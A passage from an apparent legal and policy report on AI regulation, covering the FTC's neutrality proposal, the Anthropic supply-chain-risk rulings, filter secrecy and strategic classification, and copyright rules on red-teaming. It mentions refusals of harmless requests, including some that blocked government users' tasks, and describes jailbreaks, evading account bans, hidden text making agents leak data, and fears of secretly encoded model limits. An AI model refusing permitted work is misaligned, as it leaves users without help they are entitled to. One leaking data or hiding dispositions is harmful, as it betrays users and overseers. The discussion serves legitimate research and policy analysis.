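Moriarty notes that the theory is also limited to what companies represent, so a company could build an openly left-leaning chatbot as long as it did not suggest otherwise. Public Knowledge and its partners doubt that the FTC would apply the rule so neutrally, since its examples all concern one side of a political dispute. They compare the FTC to an agency that orders a newspaper to drop its slant or print a permanent disclaimer, and warn that a later administration could use the same power over answers about vaccines or the climate. The NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the premise that removing bias makes a system less accurate.

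Support was more qualified. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) agrees that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer-protection issue but says the proposal overlooks a significant source of the problem. ICLE supports a uniform national policy on AI, and Sayyed agrees that AI companies are not exempt from deception law. Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version. A final statement would only announce how the agency intends to enforce the law, so the FTC would still have to prove deception in each case.

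### Compelled disclosure and xAI's lawsuit

An order to disclose also compels speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government has some freedom to make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. A notice that a model declines questions about nerve agents would probably qualify. Sayyed warns that a company could resist a notice requiring it to adopt the government's view that its model puts ideology ahead of users' aims.

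xAI is testing a related limit in California. A state law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used for training. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued. If xAI eventually won on the speech claim, the FTC's remedy would be harder to defend, because a company's account of its model's aims is usually more contestable than a description of its data.

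California's law exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, and systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes that only federal bodies can use. The developer of a tool that only detects malware can therefore keep its training data private, while the developer of a general chatbot trained on the same data must publish a summary.

### The government as customer

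The government has more freedom to choose a model's outputs as a buyer than as a regulator. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid. A developer may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. A vendor that breaks these terms can lose the contract and have to pay to remove its system.

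In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance requiring agencies to ask vendors for documents such as acceptable-use policies and summaries of how a model works, and to give users a way to report outputs that break the neutrality rules. A vendor can satisfy much of the order through disclosure, as under the FTC's proposal.

The order also directed the budget office to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. A security label can thus exempt an agency from the neutrality rules, whereas under the FTC's proposal it exempts a developer from a duty to disclose. Neutrality may be harder to achieve in military and intelligence work, where an agency might want a model to write propaganda. But the exception applies where outsiders are least likely to notice a slanted answer or an unexplained refusal.

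Barthold says the order "just might be constitutional" because it covers only models the government uses. Public Knowledge and its partners also think it may be permissible, but they object to applying the same ideas to the private market. Government and private models may be hard to keep separate. A developer can cheaply give a model different instructions for federal users, but retraining a separate model is expensive, so some changes made for the government could reach everyone.

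### Two refusals compared

Suppose a nursing student asks a chatbot how anthrax bacteria produce their toxin, and a biology classifier blocks the answer. Another user asks for a limerick mocking a US senator, and the model declines.

| | Anthrax question | Limerick about a senator |
|---|---|---|
| Editorial speech | The developer may refuse. A law requiring the refusal would need a very strong safety case and narrow wording. | The developer may refuse. A law requiring the refusal would almost certainly fail. |
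| Product safety | The refusal is a safety feature. A victim might call its absence a defect, but would have to show that the answer helped an attacker. | Neither the limerick nor the refusal is likely to injure anyone, so there is no claim. |
| Deception | The risk is low if the refusal is visible and the company has announced the block. | The risk is higher if the company advertises neutrality but its model mocks only the other party's senators. |

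Small changes in the facts affect each description differently. If the chatbot gave the student a vaguer answer without saying so, the deception claim would be stronger, but the editorial and product arguments would hardly change. If the model declined to mock any politician and the company announced that policy, the deception claim about the limerick would almost disappear. If the senator had threatened the developer with an investigation to get the refusal, the user might have a First Amendment claim against the senator.

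The student would be unlikely to get an answer whether the refusal is treated as speech, product safety or deception. The First Amendment does not oblige a private developer to respond, a claim under product law would require an injury, and the FTC could at most make the company disclose its block on biology questions more prominently.

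## A usage restriction treated as a supply-chain risk

Unlike an individual user, a large customer can bargain with a developer over what its model will do. The US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, spent months pressing Anthropic to drop two limits on the military's use of its model, Claude. When Anthropic refused, the department designated it a supply-chain risk under two different statutes on the same day. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. A federal judge in California ruled for the company in August 2026, and the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled against it in September. Because the facts were nearly the same, the two rulings are close to a controlled comparison of how much the outcome depends on the legal definition behind a security label.

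### The two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the defence department also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users. Judge Rita Lin lists the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the department already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might identify a target and launch a strike by itself. While those terms were in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

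In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. The dispute then escalated within ten days:

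- **24 February 2026.** Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.
- **26 February.** Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.
- **27 February.** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic".
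- **3 March.** Hegseth signed the formal determination, relying on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei.
- **4 March.** Anthropic received notice of the designation. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

Lin called the restrictions "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. It also could not see the department's prompts, so it might never have found out if an officer had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance.

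### Two definitions of the same term

Congress used the term "supply chain risk" in both statutes but defined it differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation that Congress drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
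| Notice before exclusion | Not in the statute | Required, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
| Reviewing court | An ordinary federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit only |
| Result | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost, 2–1 |

Under both statutes, the secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

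### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic's main constitutional claim was retaliation. It had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for it. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had been debating the limits of military AI, a matter of public concern, and the Supreme Court has protected speech that arises in contract talks. The government did not dispute that its actions would deter a speaker. The speech at issue was what Amodei and his colleagues said about their restrictions, so Lin did not need to decide whether Claude's output, or the way Anthropic trains it, is speech.

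She relied on the officials' own writing as evidence of motive. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had risen partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had worked under similar restrictions for two years without raising a supply-chain concern, and first raised one after the dispute became public.

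The government replied that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this partly because the department had told the court it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If that was the real fear, she reasoned, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing. But at the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth had threatened the designation only if Anthropic rejected the clause, which suggests that signing would have avoided it. Together, the hostile language and the ultimatum are good evidence that both speech and the contract term contributed to the decision.

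Lin's case against the security rationale is stronger. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no such access, and the government stopped defending the claim. The government argued instead that a poisoned update was a danger. But Anthropic has to train a new model to update Claude Gov, and the department tests each new model and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic.

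She also pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before calling it a threat. This contradiction is less damaging than it looks, because a supplier can be both indispensable and unreliable. Michael's email of 4 March is harder to explain, because two days earlier he had called the company an "unacceptable national security threat".

Lin also ruled against the department on the statute. She held that Congress had aimed section 3252 at "covert acts or hacks", and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. The department had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth told Congress that no less intrusive measure was available,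 but he did not discuss any alternatives.

Finally, Lin found a violation of due process. The designation damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for government work, so the government owed it notice and a chance to respond beforehand unless there was an emergency. She found no emergency. At a hearing, Anthropic could have corrected the department's mistake about the company's access to installed models.

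She set aside the designation and barred the agencies involved from carrying out Trump's order, but left the department free to stop buying Claude by lawful means. Anthropic lost only its claim that the president had exceeded his authority, along with some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The three judges in Washington showed some sympathy for the department in April, when they refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. They weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic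 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the exclusion. Anthropic had argued that section 4713, like section 3252, requires ill intent. CCIA, a trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority rejected Anthropic's reading because it took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under those definitions, a supplier's motive is irrelevant, and the designation depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

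The statute's wording gives each side an argument. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item on the list, which suggests that the other items don't require malice. But "or otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often read such a phrase to cover only things similar to those listed before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

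Even under the dictionary definition, it is unclear how a contract term alone manipulates a product. A clause that forbids surveillance does not change what Claude does when someone asks it to search a database. The majority responded by emphasising training, writing that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had more than once stopped the model from performing government users' tasks. It added that a recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that the model would "perform as needed and intended".

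Judge Lin's order makes both kinds of incident look less serious. The refusals she described happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. The dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in it. Nobody showed that Anthropic tried to stop that use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. The incidents support the majority's general point that a trained model may refuse unexpectedly, but they are weak evidence that Claude Gov would have done so in combat.

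The majority also rejected both constitutional claims. It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting stricter regulation of AI. In an April order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges had similarly called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the determination. On due process, the majority found that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

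Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She applied the same rules of interpretation, considered the legislative history, and concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She accused the majority of adopting a "sterilized definition" under which a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce terms the department finds too restrictive.

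Her objection applies widely because software licences often restrict what a customer may do. For example, a satellite company might forbid the use of its images to target journalists. Under the majority's reading, the company's good motive would be no defence if the department found that the restriction threatened an operation. The secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work, but courts defer heavily to such findings.

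### How far the two rulings conflict

The D.C. Circuit considered only section 4713, which is worded more broadly than section 3252, so the courts did not disagree about section 3252. A judge could consistently hold that Anthropic is not "an adversary" that might "subvert" a system under section 3252 but is a "person" that might "manipulate" a product under section 4713. On the statutes alone, the different results follow from their wording and from how two of the three appeals judges read section 4713.

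The statutes do less to explain why the courts disagreed about motive. Hegseth signed both determinations on the same day, after the same negotiation. Lin found that he was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that he was responding to its refusal of a contract term. Part of the difference comes from what each court reviewed. Lin considered the formal designation and the two public orders of 27 February, which had the most hostile language and the broadest penalties. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only a procurement decision. An official could plausibly have had a lawful reason for excluding Claude from military systems and an unlawful one for telling contractors to boycott the company.

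But the same memo supported the formal designation in California, and Lin found evidence of retaliation there too. So there is still a conflict over whether the department would have excluded Anthropic without the public quarrel. The Supreme Court asked a similar question about Congress in the TikTok case, and the answer also depended on how willing the judges were to accept the government's account.

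The due-process rulings conflict less directly. Section 4713 lets the department delay notice when there is an urgent security interest. Anthropic later asked the department to reconsider, and told the court in early June that it had received an answer. Lin saw no emergency, so she thought a hearing afterwards was not enough. The department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months, which supports her view, although the department could still have had an urgent reason to stop contractors from adding Claude to new systems.

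### Advocacy, contract terms and training

The two sides often argued as if Anthropic had done a single thing, but the case involved three:

- **Public advocacy.** Amodei wrote essays and gave interviews about AI in surveillance and war. The First Amendment protects this strongly, and none of it affects how Claude works.
- **A contract term.** Anthropic refused to permit two uses. The department could read the terms, reject them and buy another model. Enforcing them would have required Anthropic to learn of a breach and then complain, sue or stop supplying new versions.
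- **A trained disposition.** Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain principles and to decline some requests. This does affect how the model behaves, and a customer can discover it only by testing.

The contract terms, Claude's trained refusals and Anthropic's public statements could each exist without the others. If Anthropic had signed the "all lawful uses" clause, Claude might still have refused some lawful requests because of its training. A company that never spoke in public could have insisted on the same contract terms.

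The label "supply-chain risk" best fits concerns about training, since a hidden disposition might make a system fail when a soldier needs it. But the public dispute was mostly about the contract. During the litigation, the department shifted its objection from the contract to training. It first accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto" through its terms. According to an Anthropic filing quoted by Law&Crime, it then told the D.C. Circuit that its "true concern" was limits that Anthropic might secretly encode before delivering a model.

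The newer argument has some merit because testing can't reveal every disposition of a large model, but it applies to every AI supplier. To single out Anthropic, the department needed evidence that it was more likely than other suppliers to hide something, and the main evidence it offered was that Anthropic had openly stated its objections. A company planning to sabotage its product would have had good reason to sign the clause and say nothing.

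### Whether forced retraining would compel speech

The department excluded Claude instead of ordering Anthropic to change it, so neither court had to decide whether the government could demand retraining. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act made this a real possibility, however. The argument that such an order would compel speech has three steps:

1. The government generally may not make people create expression they disagree with. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a designer to make wedding websites for same-sex couples.
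2. Anthropic expresses values through Claude's training. It trains the model on a written "constitution", which Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, described to the court as "a set of normative principles" that includes respect for privacy and political freedom.
3. An order to train those principles out would therefore make Anthropic produce a model that expresses the government's values in place of its own.

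The second step is the most doubtful because courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech. The step is weakest for models that act instead of writing. An order to make Claude select targets and launch missiles looks more like an order to modify a weapon than an order to speak.

The government could also rely on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that denied federal funds to universities that gave military recruiters less access than other employers. The Court thought nobody would mistake the recruiters' message for the universities' own. Similarly, an analyst who reads a classified report from a retrained Claude Gov would probably not take it as Anthropic's opinion. An order to retrain the public version of Claude would be much harder to defend.

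The argument does not apply to the demand that Anthropic refused. The clause would have permitted the department to use the model in more ways, and Anthropic could have signed it without retraining anything. The constitutional difficulty is greater when a government customer tries to control what the supplier says or sells elsewhere, as Hegseth did when he told contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorised that order.

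### The case against a supplier's veto

Many outside groups filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The only brief for the department came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer (2026) responded to Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought the judge had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

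The argument does not depend on Anthropic having bad intentions. An officer might have ten minutes to decide whether Claude may search a large set of intercepted messages, some of them from Americans. The contract forbids "mass surveillance", but people can disagree about how many messages count as "mass". Michael said in a court declaration that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. If that account is right, a company executive could have delayed a lawful operation. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, and Amodei accepted in a public statement that the department makes military decisions.

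Critics can also object to such a veto on democratic grounds, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change surveillance law, but neither has any regular control over Anthropic's terms. Defenders can reply that the company was declining to supply a service, which private firms may usually do, and that Congress remained free to set its own limits.

These are good reasons for the department to choose a supplier that accepts its terms, but weaker reasons for the designation, because the department could have ended its contracts without designating the company. Other companies build Claude into products they sell to the military, so the department might depend on Claude without buying it directly. Section 4713 lets it exclude subcontractors for this reason. But Lin noted that Michael never mentioned subcontractors in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict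 the use of barred ones.

### The appeals

On 13 October 2026 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also argued that the department skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with Lin's. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse bases the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's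 dissent gives the other judges a developed argument to adopt.

In California, the government had appealed Lin's March preliminary order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026) reports that the appeal was still open in October. It is unclear whether the government has separately appealed the August judgment, which it ordinarily had 60 days to do.

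Both rulings stand for now. The department may use section 4713 to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Lin's judgment bars the government from enforcing the section 3252 designation or the wider boycott, so a defence contractor can still use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

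## Whether secrecy is justified and who may test

The Pentagon objected to limits that Anthropic might have hidden in Claude, but companies that run spam, fraud and abuse filters usually want to keep their own rules hidden. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Spammers, thieves and hackers change what they do to get past a filter.
2. Explaining a block teaches them what to change.
3. Filters make decisions too quickly, and too many of them, for people to review each one.
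4. Operators should therefore be free to limit notice and appeal.

Legislators have accepted parts of this argument, for example in the Digital Services Act's spam exception and in California's rules on automated decisions.

The case for secrecy is strongest when nearly everyone a filter blocks is an attacker, because attackers such as phishers adapt to evade it. But a filter also blocks people who have nothing to evade. About nine in ten of the messages blocked by the invented election filter were good.

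### When senders can see the rule

Computer scientists study this kind of adaptation as "strategic classification". *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between two players. Jury designs a classifier to judge Contestant by their original features, but Contestant can then alter those features, at a cost, before being classified. Gaming can make an ordinary classifier much less accurate, so Jury does better with a rule designed to account for it. For some kinds of cost, however, finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable.

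Suppose an email filter uses a single feature, the number of replies an address has received. Honest senders start with 30 or more, and spammers start with fewer. Anyone can buy a reply for $1, and getting past the filter is worth $25 to any sender.

| Replies required | Spammer with 10 replies | Honest sender with 40 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 30, published | Buys 20 more for $20 and gets through | Gets through |
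| 30, secret | Blocked, until the spammer discovers the rule | Gets through |
| 55, published | Blocked, because 45 more would cost over $25 | Buys 15 more for $15 and gets through |
| 55, secret | Blocked | Blocked, not knowing that 15 more would help |

The secret threshold of 30 works best while it stays secret, but a spammer can find it by adding replies a few at a time until a message reaches a test inbox, then use it for thousands of other addresses. An honest sender has one address and little reason to experiment. The published threshold of 55 doesn't depend on secrecy, since even a spammer with 29 replies would have to spend $26, but honest senders with fewer than 55 replies also have to pay to get through.

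Researchers disagree about secrecy partly because they start from different assumptions. Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, divided the designer's cost under an open algorithm by the cost under a hidden one. They assumed that people could act strategically only if the algorithm was open, which is like comparing the two thresholds of 30 before the spammer discovers the rule. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, assumed that people also try to learn and game a hidden classifier. Their "price of opacity" is the extra error that comes from hiding a classifier designed to withstand gaming, as with the two thresholds of 55. They identified a condition under which that price is positive, and they recommend disclosure when it holds.

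Later results also favour some openness. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) found that, over a long series of decisions, hiding the classifier raised the upper bound on the decision-maker's mistakes. People who can't see the current rule still try to satisfy it, and their guesses make them harder to classify. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) distinguishes users from an adversary who picks which users turn up. Choosing the classifier at random helps because the adversary can't predict it, but it works better if users see the choice before they respond. In practice an operator may not know whether it is dealing with a user or the adversary.

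These are mathematical results about simplified settings, and they depend on how hard it is to change a feature. If a spammer can get through by respelling a word, which takes almost no effort, any threshold that stops spammers will also stop honest senders, and secrecy is then one of the few defences left.

What the operator discloses also matters. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) distinguishes changing features that cause the outcome, which is real improvement, from changing features that don't, which is only gaming. A newsletter publisher who learns that readers often report it as spam can remove uninterested people from the list, which helps everyone. A publisher who learns that a particular word triggered the filter will probably just replace the word. Google already discloses information of the first kind by publishing its limit on spam complaints.

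Cryptographers settled a similar question long ago. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is easier to replace than a whole system. A filter has no exact equivalent of a key, because every decision about a stranger's message reveals a little about the rule. SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter, comes fairly close. Anyone can read its code and standard rules, but each mail server can also train part of the filter on its own users' mail, which spammers can't see. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore supports publishing a filter's general design while keeping its current settings secret.

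Field evidence on disclosure comes mainly from outside spam filtering. Colombia scored households to decide who qualified for welfare programmes. The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that after local officials obtained the scoring formula, far more scores than expected fell just on the eligible side of the cut-off. This is strong evidence that people who know a formula will exploit it, though the officials who recorded the answers seem to have done much of the cheating. In a later experiment in Kenya, Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight paid people according to how they used their phones. Rules that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change performed better than ordinary ones. Neither study measures how much a spammer learns from an explanation of one blocked message, which reveals far less than a full formula would.

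### Notice without the reason

An operator can tell a sender that it blocked a message without revealing which signal caused the block. Honest senders learn more from such a notice than attackers do. Determined spammers usually know about the block already, because they send copies to test accounts, but a clinic often doesn't know that its appointment reminders never arrive.

Automatic notices still help attackers, who can quickly learn whether the filter caught each variation they try. Without notices, they may waste days sending messages nobody sees. An operator can reduce the risk by notifying only senders who have verified their identity, or by limiting how many notices each sender receives.

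The volume of blocks makes it impractical to review every one, but most people who are blocked never appeal. The phishing filter in the invented example blocks about 10.5 million messages a day. If the senders of 1% of them appealed, and each appeal took five minutes, the company would need about 1,100 reviewers working eight-hour days. About nine in ten of those appeals would come from phishers. Identity checks and limits on repeat appeals would remove many of these, and one decision could settle a whole campaign of identical messages. High volume is therefore a good reason to restrict appeals, but not to abolish them. The argument from volume is weakest for the most serious decisions, which are much rarer. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, eventually re-examined more than 62,000 fraud findings.

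Several existing arrangements allow some review without exposing the whole filter.

| Design | Working instance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice without the reason | The code American carriers return when analytics block a call | The caller doesn't learn what to change |
| Delayed disclosure | American search warrants that let police wait, typically up to 30 days, before telling the owner | Judges can extend the delay, and a late explanation can't rescue an urgent message |
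| Confidential auditor | Yearly audits of very large platforms under the Digital Services Act | The platform hires the auditor and can cut sensitive passages from the public version |
| Aggregate error rates | Accuracy figures in platforms' transparency reports | The company measures its own errors, and an average can hide a badly affected group |
| Human appeal for severe effects | Review of the US No Fly List | The government can withhold its reasons and makes the final decision itself |

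The warrant example concerns police searches, but a filter operator could similarly reveal signals it no longer uses. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) gives some theoretical support for disclosing only part of a rule. It shows that partial disclosure can make a classifier more accurate if it helps qualified people pass without giving unqualified people enough information to pass too.

The No Fly List, which bars people from commercial flights, is a useful test because its targets are suspected terrorists and its evidence is often classified. The US government used to refuse to confirm whether someone was on it. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal court in Oregon held that this violated due process. Since 2015, American citizens and permanent residents who couldn't board a flight have been able to ask for a review, and the government tells them whether they are on the list and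 may give them an unclassified summary of the reasons. If a government can tell a suspected terrorist that he is on the list, a bank or an email provider needs a strong reason to refuse even a bare notice.

A filter with severe effects needs audits and error rates as well as notice and appeal. Notice and appeal help only people who know or suspect that something went wrong. Audits and error rates can expose a bad filter that nobody has complained about, but they come too late for someone who can't pay the rent because a bank froze an account.

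### Copyright law and the purpose of a test

Researchers can also test a system without waiting for the company to hire an auditor. American law protects them better when they look for security flaws than when they look for bias.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the statute that film studios used against Eric Corley, forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One exemption covers good-faith security research. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a parallel exemption for research on bias in generative AI. Supporters wanted to extend his proposal to discrimination, sexual imagery and other harmful outputs, under the name "trustworthiness research".

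In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register called this research valuable and probably lawful under copyright law, but recommended refusing the exemption. She concluded that section 1201 didn't prohibit the methods that researchers had described:

- **Opening a new account after a ban.** The researcher logs in with a valid password, so nobody has broken a lock.
- **Working around rate limits.** Some researchers simply add delays between requests, which OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do.
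- **Jailbreaking.** A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a model's safeguards. The system processes it like any other prompt, and a "near infinite variety of prompts" gets through anyway.

She found that the real obstacle was that companies' terms of service forbid such tests and that companies can close researchers' accounts. A copyright exemption would not change either. One research team left Baidu's chatbot out of its main study because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspensions. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, twice banned an author who was studying whether the generator copied films. The author opened two more accounts and finished the project. Neither example involved a threat under section 1201.

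The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, supported the petition. It agreed about accounts and rate limits but thought a jailbreak could violate the law if it extracted a model's hidden instructions. It also suggested that the existing security exemption could cover biased or discriminatory outputs, because producing them might count as a "security flaw or vulnerability". The Register declined to read the exemption that way. Nobody had asked to expand it through the proper procedure, and it covers only devices the researcher lawfully acquired or has permission to test.

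That condition limits when labelling research as security makes a difference. A researcher who jailbreaks a company's online chatbot without permission falls outside the exemption whether the aim is to find a security hole or a racial bias. The purpose matters more for a product the researcher owns. Researchers can rely on the exemption to break the encryption on their own voice assistant if they want to see whether hackers could take it over, but probably not if they want to see whether it understands some accents badly.

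The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes the Register's reasoning because researchers threatened with legal action over a jailbreak can now cite it. But it points out that the reasoning clarifies the law without granting an exemption, so a judge could read the statute differently. Other anti-hacking laws also still apply.

A new round is under way for section 1201 exemptions that will run from October 2027 to October 2030. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register intends to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs further evidence. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes good-faith security research, so that protection looks likely to continue. The Office has sorted requests for new or wider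 exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must file their evidence by 7 December 2026, and opponents by 22 February 2027. In 2024 the Register found no concrete example of research that someone abandoned because of section 1201, and anyone arguing for an AI exemption would need one. NTIA doubts that this process can fix all the statute's side effects, and the Register suggested that Congress might want to act.

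### What bug bounties pay for

Many technology companies run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws. These were designed for security holes, which an engineer can reproduce and repair. An AI model's biased or offensive answers are harder to handle this way, because people may disagree about whether they are flaws and fixing them may require retraining the model.

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its existing security programme, to accept reports of abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Staff from both programmes sort the reports and can pass them between the two. In July OpenAI (2026) also turned a temporary biology bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward.

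| What the tester finds | What OpenAI does with it |
|---|---|
| A way to reach data beyond the user's permissions | Sends it to the security bounty |
| Hidden text that makes an AI agent leak its user's data at least half the time | Accepts it in the safety bounty |
| One jailbreak that defeats the whole biology challenge | Pays $50,000 in the private programme |
| A jailbreak that makes the model use rude language | Treats it as out of scope |
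| A pattern of refusing harmless political requests | Has no category for it |

A jailbreak can therefore earn $50,000 or nothing, depending on the harm it might lead to. This is sensible, because helping someone build a biological weapon is far worse than swearing. OpenAI also considers other flaws case by case if they could lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. A researcher who found that a model refused to discuss the persecution of Uyghurs would struggle to meet either condition, although the finding could matter a lot to users. The bounty therefore offers little for finding that a model refuses too much, compared with finding that it answers requests it should have refused.

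Google drew a similar line in October 2025, when it launched a bounty for AI products. The bounty excluded jailbreaks and other content problems, which Google told people to report through the product's feedback tools. Google's practical reason was that fixing such problems takes long-term work on trends across many users, and a single report reveals little about those trends. But companies normally don't promise payment or a reply to people who use a feedback button.

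### Safe harbours for testers

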